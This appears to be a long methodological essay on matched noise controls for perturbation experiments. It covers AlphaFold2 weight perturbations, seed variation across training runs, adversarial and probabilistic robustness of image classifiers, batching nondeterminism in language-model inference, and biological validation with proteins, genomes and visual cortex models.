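An average over several runs can be a value that none of them produced. The two white-noise draws at depth 5 had a mean RMSD of 7.4 Å, but one structure was intact and the other had shattered. Sampling at inference can cause the same problem without any perturbation. For α-synuclein, a protein with no fixed shape, one of AlphaFold2's five models predicted a radius of gyration (a measure of how spread out the chain is) of 29.9 and 30.5 Å with two seeds and 40.1 Å with the third. The supplement reports these as an average of 33.5 ± 5.7 Å.

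A split also makes the average of a few draws unstable. Suppose noise breaks a structure a third of the time, with an RMSD of 15 Å when it does and 1 Å when it doesn't. The true mean is 5.7 Å, but the mean of three draws is 1 Å in 30% of studies and at least 10 Å in 26%. A structured change that always gave 5 Å would look worse than noise in the first group and much milder in the second. It is better to plot every draw and report both the share that fail and how severe the failures are. Mehta plots the noise seeds separately in the analysis of the pair representation, reasoning that error bars from three such values would be misleading.

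Averaging over depths can hide variation too. For α-synuclein, the average radius over all depths varied by only 0.1% to 0.9% between seeds of the same model. When Mehta compared seeds at each depth separately, the variation was 3.5% to 4.8%.

### Variation between training runs

A matched control on one set of weights can't show whether retraining the model would produce the same weakness. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) suggest it might not in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records, they found that such models could differ widely on stress tests after changes as arbitrary as a new random seed. Stress tests use inputs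 designed to reveal how a model behaves under other conditions. Their examples include images with added noise, so equal accuracy on clean images doesn't guarantee equal robustness.

More recent measurements show how much the variation depends on the outcome being measured. For ordinary prediction loss, it can be small. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the loss over five training runs of a 300-million-parameter language model was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the order of the data changed, and 0.0082 when both did. The paper interprets this to mean that a little randomness from either source is enough to cause most of the variation. That may be right, but the standard deviation would be about 0.0105 if the variances from the two sources simply added, and an estimate from five runs is uncertain by about a third.

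On other tests, retraining can matter more than the choice of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) uses retraining with a new seed as its control, because any difference between two training recipes has to exceed the difference between runs of the same recipe. The variation between training runs was about twice the error bar that researchers usually quote. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the same kind of baseline to show that two results agree. The loss curves of its matched training runs differed 4.3 to 9.0 times less than those of runs with different seeds.

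The seed can also reverse an effect. Two papers test whether language models learn better if they first train on an artificial formal language. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), models with 154 million parameters often gained in some of three training runs and lost in others, even with an identical setup. If the artificial language made no difference, a setup would still come out ahead in all three runs one time in eight, so a few consistent gains among many setups are weak evidence. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares models with and without the artificial language at the same seed, which removes some of the variation that the two runs share. Even so, at 3 billion parameters, word-for-word retrieval of text improved with only two of three seeds, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the seed doesn't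 change the direction of the effect.

Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case of a split outcome in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*. They mixed random tokens into the training text of language models, rather than adding noise to a finished model. Of four runs that differed only in their seed, two diverged, meaning that the loss rose and stayed high, and two remained stable. They therefore estimated the probability of divergence from 20 seeds per setting, counting a run as diverged if its loss exceeded its previous minimum by more than 0.5 for at least 600 consecutive steps.

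None of the 20 runs on clean text diverged at any model size. With 5% of the tokens replaced by noise, 3 of 20 runs (15%) diverged in a model with 35 layers. An experiment with three seeds would have missed that failure 61% of the time. Even with 20 seeds, three failures against none give a one-sided Fisher p of 0.12, so the evidence that noise causes divergence also depends on the rising failure rates at higher noise levels.

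Larger models may need fewer training runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token predictions of models trained with different seeds. The predictions grew apart partway through training and later became more similar again only in the larger models. Predictions also agreed more for frequent words than for rare ones.

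Variation between trained models can depend strongly on the test item. Across AlphaFold2's five models, the average size of the predicted chain varied by 2.3% for ubiquitin and 14.6% for α-synuclein. A study of ubiquitin alone would have greatly underestimated how much the models can disagree.

One set of weights is enough for a claim about a particular published model, provided the paper states that limit. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) states the limits of its evidence clearly for one of its methods. It reports accuracies of 0.692, 0.677 and 0.672 from three seeds, and notes that all three runs started from the same partly trained model and used the same test questions. Their spread therefore doesn't show how much accuracy would vary if the whole procedure were repeated.

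### A design for the collapse at depth 3

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether shrinking AlphaFold2's first three blocks breaks ubiquitin more reliably than white noise does. Mehta noticed depth 3 because it stood out among 48 depths, so a new study should fix the depth and a definition of failure before it starts. For example, a perturbation could count as breaking a model if the final structure has at least five broken bonds for at least three of four alignment samples.

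| Factor | Number | How to choose the seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of weights | 5 | Use all the published sets |
| Perturbations | 100 | SGC once, and white noise with seeds 1 to 99 |
| Alignment samples | 4 | Use a separate list of seeds, the same for every perturbation |

Crossing all three factors takes 5 × 100 × 4 = 2,000 runs. At 10.5 seconds each, they would need 5.8 hours.

The result for any one model could easily be unremarkable. If a third of the noise draws broke the model, as in Mehta's small sample, about 33 of the 99 would match SGC and p would be 0.34. The study would still estimate the failure rate under noise, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 43%.

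The stronger test uses all five models together. The researcher counts how many models SGC breaks and how many each noise seed breaks. Each seed supplies the same random numbers to all five models, scaled to match the power of SGC in each tensor. If SGC breaks all five, b is the number of noise seeds that also break all five. If a noise draw breaks each model independently with probability 1/3, it breaks all five with probability 1/243. Probably at most one of the 99 seeds would then break all five, and p would be 0.01 if none did or 0.02 if one did.

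If the models share weaknesses, more seeds will break all five at once and p will rise. This is appropriate, because agreement among such models is weaker evidence. The safeguard works only if weights in the same position have similar functions in each model. This is most likely when the models shared an early stage of training, which is also when the safeguard is most needed.

Adding 99 draws of spectrally shaped noise would bring the total to 3,980 runs, or 11.6 hours. For a slower model, it is better to reduce the number of alignment samples before reducing the number of noise draws. Nineteen draws and one alignment sample need only 100 runs, but p would rise from 0.05 to 0.10 if a single noise seed broke all five models.

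## When is a failure deterministic, and when is it a matter of chance?

Mehta calls the collapse at depth 3 deterministic under SGC and stochastic under noise. Part of this difference comes from how the perturbations are made, not from how AlphaFold2 fails, since SGC has no random part and noise varies between draws. But any one draw is fixed once the researcher has chosen its seed. A researcher who saved the draw that shattered ubiquitin and added it to the original weights again, with the same alignment sample, should get the same shattered structure.

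It is more useful to ask what the researcher can change without making the failure go away than to ask whether the failure is deterministic. A failure recurs across reruns if the same perturbation, input and weights produce it every time, whatever the sampling seeds. It recurs across inputs if the same perturbation also breaks the model on other images, prompts or proteins. It recurs across noise draws if other random directions of equal power also cause it. It recurs across trained models if the same rule breaks networks that started from different random weights.

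A failure is deterministic if it recurs every time the same perturbation is rerun, and stochastic if it occurs on some noise draws but not on others of equal power. A failure can be both. For example, noise of a given power may break the model on a third of draws, with each of those draws breaking it on every rerun.

### A smooth effect and a sharp threshold

Stochastic failure doesn't require two kinds of noise draw. Suppose each draw disturbs a model's internal state by an amount D, which varies smoothly around an average of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose also that the predicted structure tolerates disturbances below 1 and falls apart above it, with RMSD = 1 + 14/(1 + e^(−100(D − 1))) in ångströms. Ten draws spread evenly over the distribution then give these results:

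| D | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSD (Å) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 11.2 | 14.7 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

Eight of the ten structures are either almost intact or almost completely destroyed, although the disturbances form a single smooth group. The "two fate classes" Mehta reports under noise could arise the same way.

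AlphaFold2's response to SGC is steep enough to make this plausible. At a λ of 0.80, ubiquitin stayed nearly intact at almost every depth. At 0.76 to 0.77, 13 to 15 depths gave a moderate deformation of 1.5 to 5 Å. At 0.73 or below, most runs went from nearly intact to collapsed as depth increased, with little in between. Because SGC is almost pure scaling, moving λ across this whole range, from 0.80 to 0.73, multiplies its power by only about (0.27/0.20)², or 1.8.

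Recycling may make the threshold sharper. Mehta found that at moderate depths, early rounds often produced partly unfolded structures that refolded in later rounds. If the model can repair only structures that are close enough to the right one, recycling would turn small differences between draws into two distinct outcomes.

### Reading a dose–response curve

A dose–response curve plots the share of noise draws that make the model fail against noise power. Its steepness helps distinguish failure at a threshold that nearly all draws cross at about the same power from failure caused by the few draws that happen to hit a harmful direction.

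Suppose that m perpendicular directions out of d are equally harmful, and that the model fails when the squared components of the noise along them add up to more than T. White noise of power P has a variance of P/d along each direction. The probability of failure is therefore

Pr(χ²ₘ > T·d/P),

where χ²ₘ is a chi-squared variable with m degrees of freedom. The number of harmful directions determines how much more power it takes to go from occasional to frequent failure.

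| Harmful directions m | Power multiple from 5% to 50% failures | Power multiple from 5% to 95% failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 980 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.08 | 1.16 |

If 3% of draws fail, doubling the noise power is an easy way to test whether the harm comes from one direction or many. With a single harmful direction, the failure rate would rise only to about 12%, whereas with 100 such directions nearly every draw would fail. If the single direction does harm only when the noise points one way along it, as with a linear score, the failure rate levels off at 50% as the power increases.

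It is best to scale the same noise draws up and down and find the power at which each one breaks the model. Researchers should also plot failure rate against noise power separately for each input. Inputs differ in how much noise they tolerate, so averaging many steep curves can produce a shallow one, wrongly suggesting that failure depends on the noise hitting a rare direction.

Dose should be measured as power rather than as the number of blocks perturbed, because ubiquitin's uneven response to SGC shows that perturbing more blocks does not always cause more damage. Mehta's runs at half and double power vary the dose in this way, but three draws at three doses are too few to show the shape of a curve.

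### One perturbation that fails on most inputs

Early adversarial attacks searched for a new perturbation for every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found single perturbations that each changed the labels of most images. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current perturbation does not change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest extra perturbation that does. If the total then exceeds the permitted norm, the algorithm reduces it to that norm. It goes through the images repeatedly until the perturbation changes a chosen share of the labels.

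"Universal adversarial perturbations" built its perturbations from 10,000 photographs and tested them on 50,000 others. With an L2 norm of 2,000, about 4% of an average image's norm, the perturbations changed between 82% and 90% of labels on six networks. On CaffeNet, one of the six, random vectors of the same norm changed only 10% of labels.

Whether random noise changes a label probably depends more on the image than on the particular noise drawn. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that a random perturbation needs a norm of about 20,000 to change the label of most images. If the boundary for such an image is flat, noise with a norm of 2,000 would have to land ten standard deviations out to cross it, which would essentially never happen. The 10% of labels that changed must therefore mostly belong to images unusually close to a boundary.

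To explain the universal perturbations, they computed the smallest adversarial change for each of many images and found the 100 directions that best captured these changes. A random vector from this 100-dimensional subspace changed 38% of labels on new images, compared with 10% for an ordinary random vector, so different images share harmful directions. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency, since these directions might simply be coarser than white noise. Random Gabor patterns changed about half of the labels on VGG-19, so noise with the same spectrum as the universal perturbation would have been a stricter control.

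The failures recurred less often on other networks. In tests that limited every pixel change to 10 on a scale of 256 levels, a perturbation made for VGG-19 changed 78% of that network's labels and 54% to 74% of the labels on the other five networks. One made for ResNet-152 changed 84% of that network's labels but only 46% to 51% on the others. Even after VGG-F was trained on perturbed images, a newly computed perturbation changed 76% of its labels, down from 94%, and repeating the procedure brought no further improvement.

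*A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz et al., 2021) reviews universal attacks on images, audio, video and text. A perturbation that works on most inputs may still fail if it is rotated or its contrast changes before it reaches the model. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2022) introduces universal perturbations designed to survive such changes, which were up to 23% more robust than earlier ones.

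### Worst-case and probabilistic robustness

A model is robust in the worst case if no perturbation within a size limit makes it fail. Its probabilistic robustness is the probability that a random perturbation from a stated distribution leaves a correct answer correct. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents probabilistic robustness as a middle way that requires a model to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them.

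*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both on 229 image classifiers. The table gives the results for one architecture, ResNet-18, trained in three ways on small colour photographs. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks. The noise changes each pixel by a random amount up to the stated limit, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Accuracy without perturbation | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Correct answers kept, noise up to 0.03 | Correct answers kept, noise up to 0.12 |
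|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| On images with uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| On attacked images | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

The ordinary model kept nearly all its correct answers under weak noise, but the attacks made it fail on every image. Training on noise made it more resistant to noise but not to the attacks. Training on attacked images improved resistance to both, so the *PRBench* paper suggests that probabilistic robustness comes "for free" with such training.

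Training on attacked images has a drawback that the last two columns don't show, because they count only images that the model classified correctly without perturbation. Multiplying those columns by the model's accuracy without perturbation gives the share of all images it classified correctly under noise. Under the weaker noise, that share was about 92.6% for the ordinary model and about 83.5% for the model trained on attacked images. Under the stronger noise, the shares were 44.6% and 79.5%, so which model is better depends on how strong the noise is.

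The errors were also concentrated in a small share of the images, which the average doesn't show. Weak noise made the ordinary model lose 2.36% of its correct answers, but 89.8% of the images it had classified correctly stayed correct in at least 99% of noise draws. Those images can account for at most 0.9 percentage points of the loss, so the remaining tenth produced more than 60% of the errors.

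In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) train models directly for probabilistic robustness. They sample attacked images but give less weight to those with the highest loss, so that rare extreme cases don't dominate training. They report consistent gains in probabilistic robustness.

### A guarantee from random draws

A low failure rate under noise does not exclude a harmful perturbation nearby, but it can guarantee the result of a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g. For an image x, g returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to x. If f gives that label with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

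R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the label that g returns.

Adding a perturbation δ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers that give the label with probability p before the shift, the one whose probability falls most has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. Ford and colleagues' argument gives the same formula for a flat boundary, but this proof doesn't need to assume that the network's boundary is flat, because a flat boundary is the worst case. The guarantee covers only g, so f may still fail on a much smaller perturbation.

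If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. On a 224 by 224 colour image, R is again 1/167 of the noise's typical length.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower bound from random draws and accept a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high. If all n draws give the same label, the bound is 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.5, 100 unanimous draws guarantee a radius of only 0.75, and 100,000 guarantee about 1.9, even if the network would never fail on any draw. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they certified correct labels within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images and within a radius of 3 for 12%.

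When two labels are almost equally common in the vote, different sets of draws can produce different winners, so the procedure abstains if the lead is too small. With σ at 0.25, it abstained on 12% of ImageNet images after 100 draws and on 1% after 10,000.

### Fixed seeds, different outputs

A model can also give different outputs with the same seeds, weights and input if the order of its additions changes, because computers round the result of each addition. In the 16-bit format float16, numbers just above 2,048 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 after rounding, and so does adding a second 1, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding their sum to 2,048 gives 2,050.

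Servers process requests in batches to save time. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the software for graphics processors splits up sums differently depending on the size of the input, so a request can get different rounding errors depending on which other requests are in its batch. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) adds other causes, such as the block size that a program uses for matrix multiplication.

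Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how batching affects a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, when it always picks the most likely next token. They ran each text alone twice and then in a batch of 32. The two solo runs chose the same token at all 32,640 steps. Batching changed the chosen token at 62 steps, or 0.19%. At all 62, the scores of the top two tokens had been less than 0.05 apart, while only 4.3% of all steps had a gap that small.

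Batching changed more tokens when the number format was coarser. In another comparison over the same number of steps, it changed no tokens in 32-bit arithmetic, 45 in float16 and 320 in bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format. The typical disturbance was eight times as large in bfloat16 as in float16, and about seven times as many tokens changed. A threshold would produce this pattern if the number of steps with a gap below a small value is roughly proportional to that value.

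Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty point out that the disturbance is deterministic, because a batch of a given shape always produces the same one. It looks random to users because they cannot control the batch. Some shapes produce no disturbance. With texts of 384 tokens, the gap changed at about 54% of steps in batches of 8 or 16, but at none in a batch of 32. With 512 tokens, no batch size they tried had any effect. A researcher who tested only that length would wrongly conclude that the model's output doesn't depend on batching.

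Rare changes add up over a long answer because each token depends on the earlier ones. If each step has an independent 0.19% chance of a change, a 500-token answer has a 61% chance of at least one. On school mathematics problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of answers differed between solo and batched runs. Training the model to widen the gap between its two leading tokens reduced this to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The remaining changes occurred at gaps of the same size as before, so the training moved steps away from the threshold but did not reduce the disturbance.

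Accuracy can also vary with hardware and batch size, even when the model always chooses the most likely token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured this variation across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, and found that 32-bit arithmetic almost eliminated it.

For a matched noise control, the researcher should use the same hardware, number format and batch shape for the structured perturbation, the noise and the unperturbed model. Rerunning the unperturbed model with other batch sizes then shows how many outputs change without any deliberate perturbation. Mehta reduced such changes by turning on deterministic GPU operations.

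### What each pattern supports

| Pattern of failure | Reasonable conclusion | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The output changes between reruns with every seed fixed | The model is close to a threshold on that input | Whether the perturbation matters |
| One perturbation fails on every rerun with one input | This change breaks this model on this input | Whether other changes of that size would do the same |
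| One perturbation fails on most inputs, while random draws rarely do | Different inputs share a harmful direction | Whether a retrained model has the same weakness |
| Nearly all noise draws fail | The model cannot tolerate typical random changes of that power | Whether it would tolerate a particular structured change |
| Some draws fail, and the rate rises steeply with power | The power is close to a threshold that most draws share | Which part of the model sets the threshold |
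| Some draws fail, and the rate rises slowly with power on a single input | Only a few directions do most of the harm | Which directions they are |
| The structured change fails on every trained model, while noise rarely does | The weakness probably comes from something the models share | Whether that is the architecture, the data or the training method |

The depth-3 collapse in AlphaFold2 may belong in the last row, but Mehta tested noise on only one of the five sets of weights.

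## What can these tests say about proteins, genomes and brains?

A matched noise control can show that a model responds to the structure of a perturbation and not only to its size. Showing that the response reflects biology requires a different control. Suppose a damaged protein model loses its predicted contacts in the same order as the real protein. Noise of equal power tests whether other damage to the model would produce that order. The biological claim also requires testing whether something simpler, such as the distance along the chain between the residues in contact, predicts the order.

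A match between a model and an organism supports a shared mechanism only if models with other mechanisms match less often. If those other models match half the time, a match can at most double the odds of a shared mechanism.

### The order in which ubiquitin's contacts break

Mehta used the experimental literature to sort ubiquitin's native contacts, pairs of residues that lie close together in the crystal structure, into three groups. The folding nucleus has 93 contacts between a hairpin and a helix, and it breaks last when chemicals unfold the real protein. A group of 45 contacts around a loop breaks first. The third group has 112 contacts that hold the last strand in place.

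In 84 of the 192 SGC settings, all three groups lost more than half of their contacts, but not all at once. The loop group did so first in all 84. The nucleus outlasted both other groups in 67 and tied with the last strand in the other 17.

The 84 settings are not independent tests, because they are close to one another and were all applied to one protein and one set of weights. Three groups can break in only six orders, so a model with no information about stability could show the right order by chance one time in six. Distance along the chain also explains part of the order. The nucleus lies within the first half of the chain, while the other two groups mostly join parts that are farther apart. A damaged model may lose distant contacts first. This doesn't explain why the loop group breaks before the last strand, whose contacts include some of the most distant in the protein. But the loop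 region is the least sharply defined part of the crystal structure, and AlphaFold2 may have learned it less firmly for that reason alone.

Mehta cautions that the sequence of depths is not an unfolding pathway, because each depth is a separate prediction and not a moment in time. Mehta adds that the order matches the stability of the folded protein, not the order in which it folds.

Two draws of spectrally shaped noise unfolded ubiquitin without breaking its chain, so the order in which contacts broke under them can be compared with the order under SGC. If the orders match, SGC would look less special, but the claim that AlphaFold2's weights hold some contacts more firmly than others would be stronger.

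Mehta also plotted 912,384 SGC structures by their RMSD and the share of native contacts they kept. These structures covered 72.6% of the region that ubiquitin visits in physical simulations of unfolding, which together span 6.7 milliseconds at 390 K. Both sets form an L shape, but almost any gradual unfolding would trace a similar one, because a structure close to the crystal has to keep most of its contacts and a greatly extended one has to lose them. Mehta writes that noise does not reproduce the overlap. However, the noise runs supplied only 19,008 structures at three strengths, and a larger and more varied set covers more of the plot whatever its origin.

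### The pattern of flexibility without its size

Recycling produces 33 structures in each run, and some residues move more than others between them. Mehta correlated how much each residue moves between these structures with how much it moves in a 155-microsecond simulation of folded ubiquitin. Exposed residues usually move more than buried ones, so Mehta also calculated the correlation after controlling for burial.

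| Blocks perturbed | Correlation | Rank correlation | Correlation after removing burial | Agreement in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 31 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The last column is Lin's concordance coefficient, which reaches 1 only when the values are equal. At shallow depths, SGC identified the mobile residues well, but they moved about 18 times less than in the simulation (0.07 Å against 1.3 Å on average). The sizes of the movements agreed best at depth 31, where the predicted structures were no longer in the folded state that the simulation sampled. The rank correlation there was only 0.27, so the agreement probably comes from a few very mobile residues. Mehta also suspects that the two scales matched by chance.

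The correlation at shallow depths is the more interesting result. It held after the correction for burial and was stronger than the one from a simple elastic model built from the protein's shape. But it may have little to do with SGC. The predictions at these depths were about as accurate as those of the unperturbed model, and Mehta had already noticed in unperturbed runs that residues that kept shifting between rounds tended to be mobile in experiments. Computing the same correlation at depth 0 would show how much the perturbation adds. Noise runs in which the structure stayed intact would provide a second baseline.

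Neither comparison gives SGC a thermodynamic meaning. In a physical ensemble, the share of time a protein spends in a state depends on the state's free energy. The 33 structures come from successive rounds of one calculation, so we can't infer free energies or rates by counting them, as Mehta acknowledges.

### A missing fold and five different chains

KaiB, a protein in the circadian clock of cyanobacteria, switches between two folds. AlphaFold2 normally predicts only one, the fold-switched state, and Mehta tested whether SGC would reveal the other, the ground state. Mehta compared structures by TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1, with scores above 0.5 indicating the same fold. KaiB's two folds score 0.42 when compared with each other.

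SGC lowered the similarity to both folds together, with correlations between the two scores of 0.70 to 0.80 across AlphaFold2's five sets of weights, so the protein lost its structure instead of switching folds. Of 71,775 predicted structures, 31 scored above 0.5 for similarity to the ground state, but none had the ground state's arrangement of strands. Mehta concludes that the model appears not to have learned a path from KaiB's sequence to the second fold.

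That conclusion is hard to accept, because AlphaFold2 can predict the second fold when its input changes. Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting multiple conformations via sequence clustering and AlphaFold2*, divided the alignment into clusters of similar sequences and ran the model on each. The predictions for the KaiB family included both folds. So the weights can produce the second fold, but SGC failed to bring it out with the alignment and settings that Mehta used. Its failure on KaiB would mean more if SGC had found the second fold of some other switching protein as a positive control.

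Memorisation could explain much of this. Chakravarty, Porter and colleagues (2024) argue in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* that AlphaFold's successes on such proteins come from structures it saw in training, not from having learned how sequences encode two folds. The same concern applies to ubiquitin, which is heavily represented in the training data. Mehta replies that a store of memorised structures would not produce an orderly path from folded to unfolded. That is a fair objection to the idea of a literal lookup table, but a network could also memorise the folded state and lose it gradually as its weights shrink. The order of loss would then reflect how firmly the network had memorised each part.

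Even before perturbation, the five sets of weights predicted different structures for α-synuclein, a disordered protein involved in Parkinson's disease. One predicted a chain with 45% helix and a radius of gyration of 31.9 Å, while another predicted a more compact chain with no helix and a radius of 25.6 Å. SGC widened these differences. When Mehta pooled the structures from all five sets, they covered the core of the region found in physical simulations, measured by radius of gyration and the distance between the ends of the chain.

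Those two quantities rise together in any flexible chain, so a random chain with realistic bond lengths might cover the same core. Mehta predicts that future experiments will find α-synuclein in the region that all five sets of weights share. Passing that test would be more informative if the random chain failed it. Mehta also speculates that the helical predictions correspond to the form α-synuclein takes on membranes, and the compact predictions to forms that aggregate. He says that no experiment supports this yet.

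Mehta interprets agreement on ubiquitin as learned structure, the missing fold of KaiB as a limit of what the model learned, and disagreement on α-synuclein as a sign that the training data did not settle the answer. Each interpretation is plausible, but together they leave few outcomes that could count against the approach. Mehta proposes a stronger test: run SGC on many proteins and check whether the recovered structure simply tracks how well the training data covered each one. The study also used reduced alignments throughout and ran noise controls only on ubiquitin, so even the claim that the response is specific to SGC lacks a control for KaiB and α-synuclein.

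### Letting physics check the model

In AlphaFold-RandomWalk, Taneja, Llanos and colleagues (2026) add structured random noise to the Evoformer's weights. According to Mehta, they group the resulting structures and use them to start molecular dynamics, a simulation of the forces between atoms. They then estimate free energies from the simulation. The perturbed model only has to produce varied and plausible structures, and the simulation can move away from a bad starting structure. The method can therefore be useful even if the weights hold no information about energies. Its results still depend on how accurate the simulated forces are and on whether the simulation runs long enough that the starting structures don't matter.

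Another approach is to change the input in a way that has a known physical consequence. Co-folding models predict the structure of a protein together with a small molecule bound to it. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Masters and colleagues (2025) altered the residues that line a binding pocket. Replacing them all with glycine removes the side chains that hold the molecule, and replacing them with phenylalanine fills the pocket with bulky rings. The models often still placed the molecule in or near the original site.

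A model that gives the same answer after a change would do well on a noise control, but it fails this test because physics requires a different answer. The result suggests that the models rely on resemblance to familiar complexes. It doesn't show that they learned no physics, since a protein with its whole pocket replaced is unlike anything in their training data. Testing them on milder mutations with measured effects on binding would be closer to how biologists use them.

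### Shuffled genomes and deleted genes

A DNA sequence is a string of four letters, A, C, G and T, so adding Gaussian noise to it doesn't produce a valid sequence. Researchers usually shuffle the letters as a control instead. A plain shuffle keeps the number of each letter but changes how often one letter follows another. C followed by G is rare in most of the human genome, so a plain shuffle of ordinary DNA creates too many CG pairs. These pairs are common near the start of many genes, so a model might respond to them alone.

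A dinucleotide shuffle reorders a sequence but keeps the count of every pair of neighbouring letters. If each letter is a point and each pair is an arrow from its first letter to its second, the sequence is a path that uses every arrow once. Any other path that uses every arrow once has the same pairs. For example, ACAGATA can become AGATACA, because both contain AC, CA, AG, GA, AT and TA once each.

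A dinucleotide shuffle is the counterpart of spectrally shaped noise, but it preserves less. A spectrum determines how strongly the values in a list correlate at every distance, and randomising phases preserves all these correlations. The shuffle preserves them only between neighbours. It destroys the three-letter periodicity of genes that code for proteins, so it is too weak a control for a claim about anything more specific than that periodicity. Shuffling among codons that encode the same amino acid would be a closer match, because it keeps the protein sequence.

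If a model rates a real regulatory sequence above its dinucleotide shuffles, it has learned something beyond pair counts, perhaps the short motifs that proteins bind to. *DART-Eval* (Patel, Singhal and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for DNA language models, includes this comparison as one of its tests. The models performed inconsistently on the benchmark and offered no compelling gain over simpler alternatives on most tasks. Even a perfect score would show only that the model can recognise regulatory DNA. To find out whether a motif controls a gene, researchers have to change the motif in cells and measure the gene's activity.

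A similar problem arises with models that use the activity of thousands of genes in a cell to compute a vector representing its state. To simulate a deletion, a researcher removes one gene from the input and measures how far the vector moves, perhaps towards the vectors of diseased cells. Removing random genes shows how far the vector would move after any deletion. The random genes should have similar activity to the chosen one, because removing a very active gene can move the vector more, regardless of what the gene does. If 30 of 1,000 such deletions move the vector at least as far as deleting the chosen gene, the p-value is 31/1,001, or about 0.03. In a search through 5,000 genes, about 150 would reach that p-value by chance.

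This control can't distinguish causes from markers. A gene may be active only in diseased heart cells without contributing to the disease. Removing it from the input would shift the model's output toward that of a healthy cell, but deleting it from a real cell might have no effect. Deleting the gene in the laboratory can show whether it contributes to the disease. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared the predictions of several deep learning models with measurements from such experiments and found that the models did not yet predict the effects of gene perturbations better than simple linear baselines.

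### Fragile models of the visual cortex

Many neuroscientists model the visual cortex with networks trained to classify images. They pass images through the network and fit a linear formula that uses the activations of one layer to predict how strongly each voxel, a small volume of brain tissue, responds in a scanner. Many different networks predict the responses about equally well. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, looked for another way to tell the networks apart.

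One study used scans of four people viewing 1,000 images and focused on brain regions that respond most to faces, bodies and places. For each voxel, the researchers searched for a small change to an image that would shift the predicted response as far as possible. A pilot test suggested that people could not see changes of the size mainly used in the study. These changes greatly shifted the predictions of 14 standard networks. In one example, the predicted response to a face moved from near the top of the range to an extreme. Shuffled noise of the same size had little effect. Networks trained on attacked images were much more stable and predicted brain responses about as well as the standard networks.

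The control supports the claim about the models, although noise with the same spectrum would be a stricter baseline. The claim about brains needs more evidence. McNeal and Ratan Murty reason that brain responses are stable under small, irrelevant changes, so a good model should be stable too. But they did not scan anyone viewing the altered images, and they note that the effect of such targeted patterns on voxels is unknown. A person can fail to notice a change that still alters the response of some neurons. They also found that sensitivity separates the models better than accuracy does. But the number of layers would also separate models, so sensitivity is a useful measure only if the models it ranks higher are more brain-like.

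*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment on monkeys, which used a new method to attack the activity of visual neurons through the images the animals saw. The neurons were about as sensitive as units in networks trained on attacked images. This fits the preference for such networks over standard ones. It also means that greater stability is not always better, because a model would be more stable than the neurons it is meant to describe if no small change to an image could change its responses.

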